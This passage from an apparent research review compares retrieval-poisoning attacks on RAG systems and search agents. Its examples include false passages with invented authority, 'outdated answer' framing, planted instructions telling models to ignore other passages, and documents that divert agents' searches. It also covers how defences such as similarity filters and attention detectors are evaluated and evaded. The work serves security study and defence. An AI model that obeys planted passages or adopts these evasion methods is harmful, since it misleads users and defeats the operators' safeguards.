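| Plain false document, three quarters true | 7.6 | 16.8 | 2.5 |
| Signs of authority, half of documents true | 71.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Signs of authority, three quarters true | 47.0 | 42.9 | 46.1 |

A plain false document rarely misled a model when both its memory and most of the documents contradicted it. Adding signs of authority made false documents succeed more often, although these signs gave a reader no evidence to check. GPT-4o resisted plain false documents much better than GPT-3.5, but the two were about equally easy to mislead when the false document had signs of authority and three quarters of the documents were true. False documents with signs of authority succeeded 45.3% of the time on average whether two thirds or three quarters of the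 documents were true, so the extra true documents no longer helped.

Memory was not enough to protect the models. The results don't measure how much protection it gives, because the team did not run the same test on questions the models couldn't answer unaided.

In a separate test of conflicting documents, the team rewrote true documents instead of false ones. They took 323 documents that supported the correct answers to the same 600 questions and restructured each to connect all the elements of its question. They mixed each version, original and restructured, with false documents written by GPT-4. When three quarters of the documents were false, GPT-4o's accuracy was 79.7% with the original true documents and 88.2% with the restructured ones, while GPT-3.5's was 60.7% and 75.7%.

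The structure that makes a false document persuasive also helps a true one. The models seem to favour a document that puts the whole answer together, which is sensible when nobody has planted false documents. They were usually right even when most of the documents were false, so they weren't simply following the majority. Memory may explain this, but the team hadn't limited this test to questions the models knew.

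### Other single-passage attacks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues' attack, CorruptRAG, presents the true answer as outdated and the false one as current. One version uses fixed wording, and in the other a language model rewrites the text. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later expanded the same idea into a longer account of how new findings corrected the accepted answer. The table compares these attacks with AuthChain and with *Divide and Doubt*, whose main test planted five passages. All five attacks are black-box.

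| Study | What the attacker has, besides the question and a false answer | Readers | Planted passages | k | Attack success rate on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One Shot Dominance* | Nothing more | Six models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 5 | 85–90% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | The true answer | Four GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 1 | 5 | 84–98% |
| Lu and colleagues | Another model's answer, used as the true one | Four open models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | 1 | 5 | 74–80% |
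| Zhao and colleagues | Replies to six earlier queries to the system | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 5 | 82% |
| Chen and colleagues | The true answer | Three open models, 7 or 8 billion parameters | 5 | 5 | 90–92% |

These success rates can't be used to rank the attacks because the studies tested and scored them differently. Chen and colleagues' attack could fill the whole input with false text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues chose their own 100 questions, while *One Shot Dominance* and Zhao and colleagues used those from *PoisonedRAG*. To score an attack, *One Shot Dominance* searched the reply for the false answer, while Chen and colleagues didn't count replies that also contained the true answer. The other two 2026 studies had a language model judge whether the reply adopted the false answer.

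Comparisons within one study are safer. Zhao and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both reran earlier attacks with one planted passage.

| Attack success rate on HotpotQA, one planted passage (%) | Earlier figure | Rerun by Zhao and colleagues | Rerun by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 49–69 | 33 | 22–46 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 89–97 | 49 | 55–63 |
| AuthChain | 85–90 | 63 | 67–70 |

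The earlier figure for PoisonedRAG comes from the AuthChain tests, and the other two come from the studies that introduced the attacks. Every rerun gave a lower result. Scoring can explain nearly all of PoisonedRAG's drop in Zhao and colleagues' test, because their 33% is close to the 35 endorsements that Dahal and Xiong's judge found on the same questions with a similar model. CorruptRAG's drop is larger and could also reflect the different questions and reader models. AuthChain beat CorruptRAG in both reruns, although CorruptRAG's published figures are higher.

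Lu and colleagues' numbers need particular care. They searched only the 200 genuine passages linked to their 100 questions, plus 100 planted ones, rather than all of Wikipedia. A third of the corpus was therefore false, and planted passages filled about two of the five retrieved places on average, even though only one concerned the question. In their main test, ToxicRAG succeeded on 80% of HotpotQA questions with Llama-3-8B. In a later comparison of retrievers, what seems to be the same set-up gave 70%. That 10-point difference is about as large as ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain, which was 7 to 11 points.

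The most successful attack also depends on the reader model and the questions. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes a passage that names the correct answer and openly denies it, an approach that Zhao and colleagues expected modern models to resist. This attack had the highest success rate on all three datasets with Mistral-7B, but others did better on some other models. Zhao and colleagues' attack had the highest success rate on HotpotQA, but on the Bing queries of MS MARCO it succeeded on 40% of questions, compared with 60% for CorruptRAG.

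### One planted passage or several

Tests with five planted passages hardly distinguish one attack from another. Chen and colleagues compared eight attacks on HotpotQA, and six of them succeeded 85% to 92% of the time against systems without a defence. Zhao and colleagues tested five attacks with only one planted passage, and success rates ranged from 33% to 82%, so differences in the text itself became visible.

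Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted passages from one to five, with the number retrieved fixed at five. They averaged the results over three readers and nine systems, eight of which had some defence. Their own attack became more successful with each added passage. The version of PoisonedRAG that has no access to the retriever did worse with two passages than with one, then improved as the number rose to five. This may be because some defences detect two similar passages more easily than one, and two are still too few to crowd out the genuine text.

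In a related test on HotpotQA and Natural Questions together, Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded 52.8% of the time on average with two passages and 64.7% with five. The first false passage can thus cause most of the errors. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports the same pattern for research agents that search repeatedly, with 54.7% adopting the false conclusion after one misleading document and at most 61.0% after several.

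Adding true passages reduces the effect of a false one if they contain the answer. In *MIRAGE* (2025), the success of a single planted document fell steadily as the number of correct documents in a biomedical collection rose from one to five. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that CorruptRAG succeeded about as often with 30 retrieved passages as with five, presumably because few of the extra passages answered the question.

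### Reasoning models

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering has more opportunity to compare passages and notice a conflict. *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B with a reasoning model of the same size, trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. The study planted one document for each of 100 MS MARCO questions. Documents that told the model to ignore the other passages succeeded on 65% of questions with the ordinary model and 32% with the reasoning model. The success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 58% to 51%, while that of documents imitating a line of reasoning rose slightly, from 56% to 61%.

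Only the first of these changes is clearly larger than chance would produce with 100 questions. The study concludes that earlier poisoning attacks in general are much less effective against reasoning models, but its results support this mainly for planted instructions. Ordinary false statements still misled the reasoning model about half the time. All the attacks succeeded less often as the reasoning models grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

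In the follow-up *AdversarialCoT*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested larger reasoning models on HotpotQA. They again planted one document that imitated reasoning, with five documents retrieved, and checked every outcome by hand.

| HotpotQA, 100 questions | Planted document retrieved | Success once retrieved | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, first version of the document | 86% | 54.7% | 47% |
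| Qwen3, after revision | 97% | 82.5% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5, first version of the document | 85% | 45.9% | 39% |
| GLM-4.5, after revision | 96% | 74.0% | 71% |

The overall rate is the product of the two columns before it. Revision made the documents somewhat easier to retrieve, but most of the gain came from misleading the model more often once it had the document. The test favored the attacker, who could see the system's reasoning and retrieved documents and revise the planted text up to three times. AuthChain had no such feedback from its target, so its 87% and these models' 71% to 80% don't measure the same risk. Documents revised against one model were usually less effective against another.

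Song and colleagues showed on HotpotQA that one document can mislead the reasoning models Qwen3 and GLM-4.5. They did not run the older attacks on these models, so their results don't show whether imitated reasoning works better than a plain false statement. Both models date from 2025, and the strongest models of 2026 may behave differently.

### Gullible, or answering from what is there?

On a two-hop question, the false answer can be a reasonable one, so a high attack success rate does not necessarily mean the model is gullible. For example, in the question about the headquarters of Sachin Warrier's former employer, the planted text may be the only passage that directly states an answer if the search misses the passage on Tata Consultancy Services. A model instructed to answer from the passages then has good reason to use it. The main HotpotQA results for AuthChain and CorruptRAG record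 whether the planted passage reached the model, but not whether both gold passages did. Their success rates therefore combine cases where the model had enough true evidence to reject the false answer with cases where it did not.

Accepting a correction isn't always a mistake, even when the true answer is also in view. One of Lu and colleagues' examples asks who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film "Sense and Sensibility". The answer is Greg Wise, but the planted passage attributes the role to Hugh Grant and describes newly catalogued studio contracts that supposedly correct the old cast lists. Wikipedia does contain errors that later evidence corrects, so a newer source that cites specific documents would normally deserve more weight. A model with five passages and no further search can't check whether the contracts exist, as a person could.

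Failures on the memory test are harder to excuse, because GPT-3.5 had answered the questions correctly unaided and at least half of the documents supported those answers. The two kinds of false document differed only in the added appearance of authority. For GPT-4o, adding it raised the attack success rate from 2.5% to 46.1% when three quarters of the documents were true. Some of the replies scored as successes may have mentioned the false answer only to reject it, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a rise. Any attacker can invent an endorsement, so a careful reader should give an unverified one little weight. *MIRAGE* describes a similar failure in which a model dismissed a genuine Reuters report as "evolving, conflicting early accounts" and preferred the more detailed planted document.

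The design of the system also matters. *Architecture Matters* (2026) tested four kinds of RAG system against planted CorruptRAG passages. Ordinary RAG gave the false answer to more than four in five of the questions it could otherwise answer, while the most resistant design did so for 24.4%. Without an attack, the two were almost equally accurate, at 92.0% and 91.5%. A different way of handling the same corpus avoided many of the errors, so the planted passages must often have left a reasonable alternative to the false answer.

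## Defences tested on HotpotQA

Most defences against planted text change which passages reach the reader or how the reader uses them. A system can lower its attack success rate by refusing to answer, so its accuracy also matters, both with and without planted text.

RAG Security Bench (RSB), by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, is the broadest comparison on HotpotQA and covers 13 attacks and seven defences. Seven of the attacks are meant to produce a chosen wrong answer, and the other six are meant to make the system refuse to answer. The reader was again GPT-4o-mini, with five retrieved passages. The table shows four of the defences.

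| Defence | Correct, PoisonedRAG attack | Attacker's answer, PoisonedRAG | Correct, CorruptRAG attack | Attacker's answer, CorruptRAG | Correct, no planted text retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 81% | 0% | 99% | 97% |
| InstructRAG | 27% | 63% | 9% | 86% | 86% |
| AstuteRAG | 29% | 71% | 3% | 97% | 93% |
| RobustRAG | 40% | 36% | 32% | 38% | 85% |
| TrustRAG | 60% | 6% | 60% | 9% | 59% |

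Under both attacks, planted passages filled all five places. The last column comes from another attack, whose passages the retriever never returned, so the reader received only genuine text. That attack used a separate set of 100 questions, so comparisons with the other columns are approximate.

The other three defences in RSB had almost no effect. Rewording the question before the search left PoisonedRAG's success rate at 79% and CorruptRAG's at 99%. One detector flags text that a language model rates as improbable, and another flags passages with unusually long vectors. Both missed every PoisonedRAG passage, because these are fluent paragraphs written by a language model.

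### More passages, or more true ones

The simplest way to dilute false passages is to retrieve more passages. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who introduced CorruptRAG, report that on HotpotQA their dilution defence cut the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG passage from 83% to 1%, but that of a CorruptRAG passage only from 98% to 74%.

The defender retrieved ten passages instead of five, but also had GPT-4o-mini write five passages supporting the correct answer to each targeted question and added them to the corpus. These figures therefore don't show the effect of retrieving more passages alone. To write the added passages, a real defender would have to know in advance which questions the attacker had chosen, and their answers.

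Retrieving more passages offers little protection by itself. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted three PoisonedRAG passages for each HotpotQA question and used Llama-2-13B as the reader. Retrieving ten passages instead of five lowered the attack success rate from 76% to 74% and raised accuracy from 22% to 26%.

Adding true passages weakens CorruptRAG less because its text calls the true answer outdated. A model that accepts this claim can disregard five true passages as easily as one. RSB found a similar difference in its corpus. With five true passages added per question, CorruptRAG succeeded on 47% of questions, more than twice PoisonedRAG's rate, although its text made up a smaller share of the retrieved passages (36% against 50%). With thirty added, CorruptRAG's success rate fell to 12%.

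### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG prevents a planted passage from influencing how the model reads the others by having the model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately. It then counts the keywords in these answers and writes a final answer from the most common ones.

With this design, the defender can prove for some questions that the system will answer correctly whatever the planted passages contain, provided there are no more than a stated number of them. In a simplified version, at most m passages are planted, and the system keeps only keywords that occur in more than m of the separate answers. The planted passages therefore can't get a false keyword accepted by themselves. But they may displace m genuine passages, so the true keyword is certain to be kept only if at least 2m + 1 of the original answers contained it. To guarantee a correct answer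 against even one planted passage, at least three of the genuine passages must each lead to the true answer.

HotpotQA questions rarely have that much support, and reading the passages in isolation should worsen the problem. A careful model would respond to the question about the headquarters of Sachin Warrier's former employer as follows.

| Passage read alone | Careful answer |
|---|---|
| Warrier used to work for Tata Consultancy Services | Unknown, because the passage names no city |
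| Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Mumbai | Unknown, because the passage doesn't mention Warrier |
| Planted: Warrier's former employer has its headquarters in Delhi | Delhi |

The false answer gets one vote and the true answer gets none. Without an attack, the system should refuse to answer, even though the two gold passages together contain enough information to answer the question.

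The RSB results don't confirm that two-hop questions suffer more. When no planted text was retrieved, RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 12 points on HotpotQA and by 15 on Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough to answer the question. On both datasets, most of the lost answers were refusals, which made up 13% of replies on HotpotQA and 14% on Natural Questions.

HotpotQA's shortcuts probably explain part of this. A less careful model that reads only the passage on Tata Consultancy Services may answer "Mumbai" without identifying who worked there, just as the one-paragraph model of 2019 answered many questions without the linking passage. The model may also have learned the answer in training. Zhang, Xin and colleagues also drew these questions from those that the undefended system had not refused, which favours easy ones. Testing the prediction properly would require a separate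 score for questions that need both passages.

RobustRAG's guarantee also does not explain its results under attack. All five passages were planted, so no genuine passage could outvote them, yet the defence cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 81% to 36%. The improvement must have come from the model's memory or from the extra steps between the passages and the final answer. Voting seems a better explanation for the results of Jiao and colleagues' tests, which used Llama-2-13B and ten retrieved passages. RobustRAG lowered the attack success rate from 74% to 33% with three planted passages, but only from 77% to 62% with five.

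### Checking the passages against the model's memory

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG have the model compare the passages with what it already knows. InstructRAG, as RSB ran it, tells the model to explain how the passages support its answer, and to rely on its own knowledge if they are useless or harmful. AstuteRAG has the model first write down what it knows about the question, then merge this text with the retrieved passages and answer from the result.

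InstructRAG and AstuteRAG both worked well against text that only urges the model to refuse. One such attack made the undefended system refuse 95% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 3% under InstructRAG and 11% under AstuteRAG. Both defences did much worse when the planted text contained a competing answer. Under AstuteRAG, the model has one account from memory and five passages that contradict it. CorruptRAG, which also supplies a reason to distrust the remembered answer, succeeded 97% of the time.

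TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages by similarity, removes groups that look planted, and then prompts the model to answer from its own knowledge and the remaining passages. Its attack success rates of 6% and 9% are by far the lowest in the RSB table, but its accuracy was about 60% with or without an attack.

Under the PoisonedRAG attack, the filter removed all the planted passages, leaving the model with none. The 60% accuracy is therefore roughly what GPT-4o-mini could achieve from memory. Accuracy was no higher when all five passages were genuine, although it would have been 97% without the defence. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that the filter often deleted every retrieved passage even when all were genuine. This probably explains only part of the drop, because the filter deleted 31% of the genuine passages in this test, and answering 31% of the questions from memory would lower accuracy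 by only about 12 points. The step that combines memory with the remaining passages seems to lose correct answers too.

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) saw the same behaviour in TrustRAG's released code. On Natural Questions, with the standard PoisonedRAG passages, the filter left no text for 84 of 100 questions.

True passages that agree with one another make the problem worse, because the filter treats agreement as a sign that passages were planted. After RSB added five true passages per HotpotQA question, TrustRAG deleted 95% of the genuine passages retrieved during the PoisonedRAG attack. With thirty added, the undefended system answered 88% of the questions correctly under that attack, while TrustRAG answered 59% correctly. TrustRAG also gave the attacker's answer slightly more often (9% against 5%).

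HotpotQA also makes defences that rely on what a model has memorized look more effective than they are, because its questions concern public facts from Wikipedia. A company's internal documents contain facts that no model has memorized, so a system that discarded those documents would have little information to base its answers on.

### Looking for a cluster of similar passages

GuardRAG also groups similar passages, but it removes at most one group and doesn't use the model's memory. Jiao and colleagues developed it after finding that planted passages for the same question resembled one another more than they resembled genuine ones in 896 of the 900 cases they examined.

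The system retrieves ten passages instead of five, drops near-duplicates and clusters the rest by the distance between their vectors. It then scores each cluster that has at least three passages:

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(number of passages + 1) ÷ average distance from the cluster's centre.

The system deletes the cluster with the highest score, which is a large, tight group of passages that closely match the question. With Llama-2-13B and three planted passages, this cut the attack success rate from 76% to 8% when the system retrieved five passages, but accuracy reached only 60%. Retrieving ten raised accuracy to 86% and lowered the attack success rate to 3%. The extra passages evidently help because some evidence has to remain after the deletion.

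Jiao and colleagues compared GuardRAG with three other defences, giving each the same ten passages per question. One of the three, ReliabilityRAG, looks for contradictions between passages. Each table cell shows the attack success rate, then accuracy.

| Defence on HotpotQA | GPT-4o, three planted | GPT-4o, five planted | Llama-2-13B, three planted | Llama-2-13B, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
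| None | 32% / 60% | 30% / 73% | 74% / 26% | 77% / 30% |
| RobustRAG | 30% / 70% | 33% / 67% | 33% / 66% | 62% / 38% |
| InstructRAG | 27% / 72% | 87% / 14% | 44% / 42% | 80% / 12% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 16% / 84% | 46% / 54% | 18% / 78% | 48% / 54% |
| GuardRAG | 6% / 92% | 8% / 84% | 3% / 86% | 6% / 88% |

GuardRAG's lead is large for both readers, but some of the GPT-4o figures are odd. The undefended system answered more questions correctly with five planted passages than with three. InstructRAG nearly tripled the attack success rate with five, whereas RSB found that InstructRAG helped. Scoring by word search doesn't explain the InstructRAG result, because the replies rarely contained both the correct answer and the wrong one.

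Without an attack, GuardRAG answered 90% of questions correctly while deleting 11.4% of the genuine passages. If it deleted passages at random, a two-hop question would lose at least one gold passage about 21% of the time (1 − 0.886²). Accuracy stayed high, so the deleted passages must often have been unnecessary, or the model must have answered correctly without them. When Jiao and colleagues added reworded copies of the correct passages, GuardRAG deleted 35.6% of the genuine passages and accuracy fell to 72%.

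GuardRAG also offers little protection against AuthChain or a single CorruptRAG passage, because one planted passage can't form the cluster of three that the method needs. An attacker who plants several passages can make them less alike. Jiao and colleagues tested an attacker who used feedback from the defence to choose the five least detectable passages out of 15. GuardRAG then removed 72% of the planted text, and the attack succeeded on 23% of questions, still far below the 77% without a defence. An attack that only split the five passages into two differently written groups succeeded on 6%.

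### Watching the model's attention

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, look for planted text inside the reader. A language model assigns attention weights to the words in its input as it writes each word of its answer. Their detector, D-SCAN, adds up these weights for each passage and divides by the passage's length. It then converts the results into shares wₖ that sum to 1 and calculates their entropy:

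H = −Σ wₖ ln wₖ.

Entropy (H) is high when attention is spread evenly across passages and low when one passage gets most of it. If five passages have equal shares, H is ln 5, or 1.61. If one passage has a share of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, H falls to 0.78. Ren and colleagues found lower entropy when the input included planted passages, and trained a simple classifier on this and related measures.

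In the HotpotQA test of D-SCAN, two of five retrieved passages were replaced with PoisonedRAG text. Using ten generated answers per question, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.833, which means that a randomly chosen poisoned input got a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one 83.3% of the time. With one answer, as in ordinary use, the AUROC was 0.801. These numbers measure only detection, not how many false answers the detector would prevent or how many correct ones it would lose. The method also requires access to the model's internal weights, which companies that sell a model as a service usually don't provide.

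A genuine passage that contains the whole answer should also attract most of the attention, so HotpotQA's shortcuts could cause false alarms. HotpotQA did have the lowest score of the three datasets, but 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has almost as many shortcuts, had the highest (0.934). A more serious weakness of the test data is passage length. Kumar and Sahaym found that the planted passages were 119 to 162 words long, while every genuine one had exactly 100. Word count alone separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.999.

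### Why a good ranking isn't enough

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks passages, but a working filter also needs a threshold for deleting them. Suppose genuine passages have suspicion scores of at most 0.3, planted ones score at least 0.7, and the filter deletes anything above 0.5. If an attacker rewords the planted passages so that they score 0.4, they still rank above every genuine passage and the AUROC is still a perfect 1, but the filter deletes none of them.

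Kumar and Sahaym got nearly the same result with a detector they had trained themselves. Their planted medical passages were shorter than the genuine ones, so they added shuffled words to bring the planted passages to normal length. The AUROC stayed at 0.953, but the share of planted passages that the filter missed rose from zero to 98.6%. Resetting the threshold to one that wrongly deleted 5% of genuine passages would have reduced the misses to 32.1%, but a defender who doesn't know that the attack has changed has no reason to do this.

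They also found that many detectors' results may depend on how researchers construct the planted text. PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question at the start of each passage to help retrieval, so all 500 of its HotpotQA passages contain the question word for word. Someone could delete them all by searching for the question, without judging whether anything in them is true.

An attacker loses little by removing the question from the planted passages. On Natural Questions, 93% of the shortened passages were still retrieved in a corpus of about 24,000 texts. RAGuard, a filter that examines the wording of each passage, missed 19.1% of the planted text before this change and 76.3% after it. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, so here the filter got worse at ranking passages as well as at deciding which to flag. Kumar and Sahaym did not run this test on HotpotQA, but the attacker would probably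 lose even less there, because false text without the question took 99% of the retrieved places in the original PoisonedRAG experiments.

TrustRAG depends much less on the repeated question. Given the same ten passages, its filter removed 99.6% of the planted text when that text included the question and 98.0% when it did not. TrustRAG and GuardRAG both rely instead on the similarity of five passages written to support one false answer.

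Of the 21 published defence evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, at least eight used passages containing the target question, and five used passages with unusual lengths or repeated text. Twelve did not report how many genuine passages the filter deleted at the threshold it used. Even a low deletion rate matters for two-hop questions, because a filter that deletes 5% of genuine passages, independently of one another, would remove at least one of the two gold passages for almost 10% of questions.

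### Storing facts in a graph

Some systems change the index instead of filtering the results. In GraphRAG, a language model reads the corpus in advance and extracts entities and the relations between them. The system joins these into a knowledge graph and retrieves from it to answer questions. For the Warrier question, the graph would connect Warrier to Tata Consultancy Services and the company to Mumbai, so the system could follow these links without having to find a second passage by its wording.

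*GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) reports that ordinary poisoning attacks work less well on GraphRAG than on ordinary RAG. A likely reason is that GraphRAG breaks a poisoned passage into separate facts and places them alongside the true ones, so the passage gains less from resembling the question.

The study also found that attacks work better when they target relations shared by several questions. A false relation placing Tata Consultancy Services in Delhi could affect every question that leads to the company's headquarters, whichever employee it starts from. Dahal and Xiong's split-knowledge attack on ordinary RAG often failed because the two passages it needed didn't reach the reader together. A graph removes that obstacle by joining the two facts at the company's name. The usual samples of 100 HotpotQA questions would hardly reveal this danger, because they cover such varied subjects that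 few questions are likely to share a fact.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

After a user reports a wrong answer, the operator can try to find the passages responsible and delete them. One test is to remove each retrieved passage in turn and ask the question again. This can expose a single planted passage, but if five passages support the same false answer, removing one leaves four others that can produce it.

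Giving the model each passage alone avoids that problem. In Dahal and Xiong's experiment with five planted passages, it would have identified at least one planted passage responsible for each false answer. The test would miss a false answer that depends on a planted and a genuine passage together. It could also wrongly flag a genuine passage, such as one about another company's headquarters, if the model answers from it without checking who worked there.

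Kumar and Sahaym's survey includes two systems built to trace planted passages, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin. The reported results for both include how often they flag genuine passages. In RAGOrigin's released data, all 500 planted passages contain the target question and none of the 9,500 genuine ones do. Searching for the question's text would find every planted passage without flagging any genuine ones, so good results on this data are weak evidence that a system could trace a planted passage written without the question.

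## Search agents that meet a false document

A search agent reads its first results before choosing what to look for next and when to answer, whereas a system that searches once has to answer from whatever it retrieves. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that early findings change an agent's later queries, which documents it chooses and when it stops. The documents it reads are therefore a selective sample of those available.

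In the question about the headquarters of Sachin Warrier's former employer, if a planted passage names the wrong employer, the agent's next search will be about the wrong company. If the passage says the former employer is based in Delhi, the agent may stop searching. But unlike a single-search system, the agent can also look up Tata Consultancy Services, find the passage that gives Mumbai, and reject the planted one.

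### Diverted searches on HotpotQA

In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested an attack designed for agents. The attack plants several documents that lead the agent from one search to the next, away from the question. They ran it on two agent frameworks, ReAct and WebThinker, and compared it with older attacks that used the same number of planted documents. They counted an answer as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the reply.

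| HotpotQA (%) | Correct, no attack | Correct, PoisonedRAG | Attacker's response, PoisonedRAG | Correct, KidnapRAG | Attacker's response, KidnapRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ReAct | 68 | 44 | 8 | 20 | 39 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ReAct | 75 | 56 | 8 | 20 | 64 |
| QwQ-32B, WebThinker | 71 | 64 | 4 | 35 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, WebThinker | 68 | 57 | 9 | 46 | 23 |

PoisonedRAG's low success rates don't show that agents resist ordinary false answers. In this test, the response the attacker wanted was a harmful text unrelated to the question, and a passage can hardly make such a text look like the answer. KidnapRAG's last document instructs the model to produce the text, so the test measures whether agents follow planted instructions more than whether they accept false claims.

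Choi and colleagues compared each agent's reasoning steps with and without the attack. One score measured how far the steps departed from the undisturbed ones, and another measured whether they moved closer to the attacker's response than to the correct answer. Under the older attacks, the agents mostly stayed near their normal path or did not move towards the attacker's response. For example, one agent was asked whether Broughtonia and Laeliocattleya are both orchids. It read a planted claim that Broughtonia is not, noted that the information conflicted, and went on to search for Laeliocattleya. Under KidnapRAG, both scores were high, and the agents' preference for the correct answer fell or failed to recover after the first diversion.

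To test whether the sequence of documents matters, Choi and colleagues merged the planted text into a single document. The attack's success rate fell from 39% to 12% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 51% to 6% for QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B then answered 68% of questions correctly, compared with 71% without an attack. An agent that retrieves one strange document can evidently return to the question at its next search. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the sequence, though, because linked documents also expose the agent to planted text in several rounds instead of one.

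Diversion can reduce accuracy even if the attacker's answer never appears. When the team left out the final document, the attack's success rate was zero, but Qwen2.5-32B answered only 24% of the questions correctly. QwQ-32B recovered better, answering 61% correctly.

The table shows the highest success rate that Choi and colleagues found for each model after trying chains of several lengths. At the other lengths, QwQ-32B's rate ranged from 19% to 45%. The attacker could see the agent's reasoning and search queries. Without that access, the rate for QwQ-32B fell to 38%, while DeepSeek-R1-32B's stayed at 23%. Two defensive prompts and a passage filter each lowered QwQ-32B's rate to between 10% and 18%, but they worked less consistently with the models in ReAct.

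### One false summary against two chains of records

*DRNoise* (2026) tests agents with a plausible document that states a wrong answer but contains no instructions. Its 100 tasks, which don't come from HotpotQA, also require an agent to combine facts from several documents. One task is to find the supplier whose safety certification was still valid on 31 March 2024 and whose three deliveries that month all arrived on time. The answer is Brindle Components, but no single document gives it. The agent has to match supplier codes to names in a directory, check when certifications expire, and compare scheduled with actual arrivals. A second chain of payment, certification and gate records leads to the same answer.

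Each task has two versions of the corpus. Both contain the two chains of true records among the documents of BrowseComp-Plus. The second also contains one false summary, which the records contradict. In this case, it is a short trade-publication review that names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions. Nothing else differs, so if an agent regularly solves tasks in the first version and fails them in the second, the added document must be the cause.

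| Average of three runs (%) | Correct, true records only | Correct, false summary added | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

The last column is the study's main measure:

conditional deference = tasks that switch to the false answer ÷ tasks answered correctly without the false document.

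In the single GPT-5.4 run that the team used for its follow-up tests, the agent solved 81 tasks from the true records. With the false summary in the corpus, it gave the false answer to 68 of those 81, a conditional deference rate of 84.0%. Of the other 13 tasks, it solved 12 again and gave a different wrong answer to one.

An ordinary attack success rate for this run would be 87%, because it would include the 19 tasks that the agent had failed before, and the agent gave the false answer to all of them. Conditional deference excludes those tasks, so a high value can't be due to tasks that were too hard for the agent. The measure is less reliable for a weak agent. Qwen3-32B lost only seven points, but it had solved just 13 tasks before, so the small loss doesn't show that it is robust. Yes/no tasks could also inflate the measure, since any wrong answer to them is the false one, but there were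 only ten of these, and GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on at least 62 of the other 71 tasks it had solved.

### Stopping early and misjudging the evidence

An agent can give the false answer because it never found the records that refute it, or because it found them and misjudged them. *DRNoise* writes the total risk as the sum of these two cases:

P(false answer) = P(not refuted) × P(false answer, given not refuted) + P(refuted) × P(false answer, given refuted).

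Here "refuted" means that the agent has retrieved enough true records to rule out the false answer. In a simple model, the agent needs m more steps to get there and stops with probability s before each one. If it always repeats the false claim when it stops early and always judges correctly once it has the records, the chance of a false answer is 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ. With s = 0.2 and m = 5, that is 67%. A larger search allowance would not help this agent, because it stops of its own accord. The team did not measure s or m, but several tests with GPT-5.4 roughly separate the two causes.

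With the false summary in the corpus, the agent averaged 4.5 searches, down from 7.1, and retrieved a complete chain of records on 16 tasks, down from 45. Every run still retrieved at least one true record as well as the summary. In the clean corpus, the agent reached at least 36 of its 81 correct answers without a complete chain, perhaps because it mixed records from both chains or guessed from partial evidence.

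The team then changed the agent's instructions or its access to the evidence.

| GPT-5.4 with the false summary present | Correct, out of 100 | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify the answer | 28 | 69.1% |
| Warning about summaries that state an answer | 67 | 19.8% |
| Requirement to cite at least two records | 64 | 21.0% |
| One chain replaced by a true report that states the answer | 63 | 35.8% |
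| All records supplied, no searching | 91 | 8.0% |

When GPT-5.4 had all the records in its input, it solved all 100 tasks without the false summary and 91 with it, so it could nearly always reject the summary once it had the evidence. Because only nine answers were wrong, it must have solved at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which the search agent had been misled. Most of the damage therefore arose during the search. Early stopping may not account for all of it, because supplying the records also removed the unrelated search results and the need to write good queries.

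GPT-5.4's response to instructions supports the same explanation. A specific warning raised its score from 12 to 67, even though its tools and documents stayed the same. It could find the records but usually didn't look for enough of them.

The agent also misjudged evidence it had found. In 10 of the 68 cases, it had retrieved a complete chain and still gave the false answer. The team examined three runs closely. In one, the agent twice retrieved a delivery record showing that a shipment from Rook Machining was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06, but it still named Rook Machining as the supplier with no late deliveries. It had made nine searches, compared with five in the clean corpus, so stopping early didn't cause this failure. In another, the agent stopped after two searches, before it had anything that contradicted the false answer. The team picked these runs to illustrate different failures,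 so the runs don't show how common each one is.

Conditional deference depended partly on the source of the false claim. It was 54.3% for a hedged, anonymous forum post, 82.7% for an official audit report, and 84.0% for the trade review. The problem also appeared in a different agent framework, MiroFlow, where GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22%.

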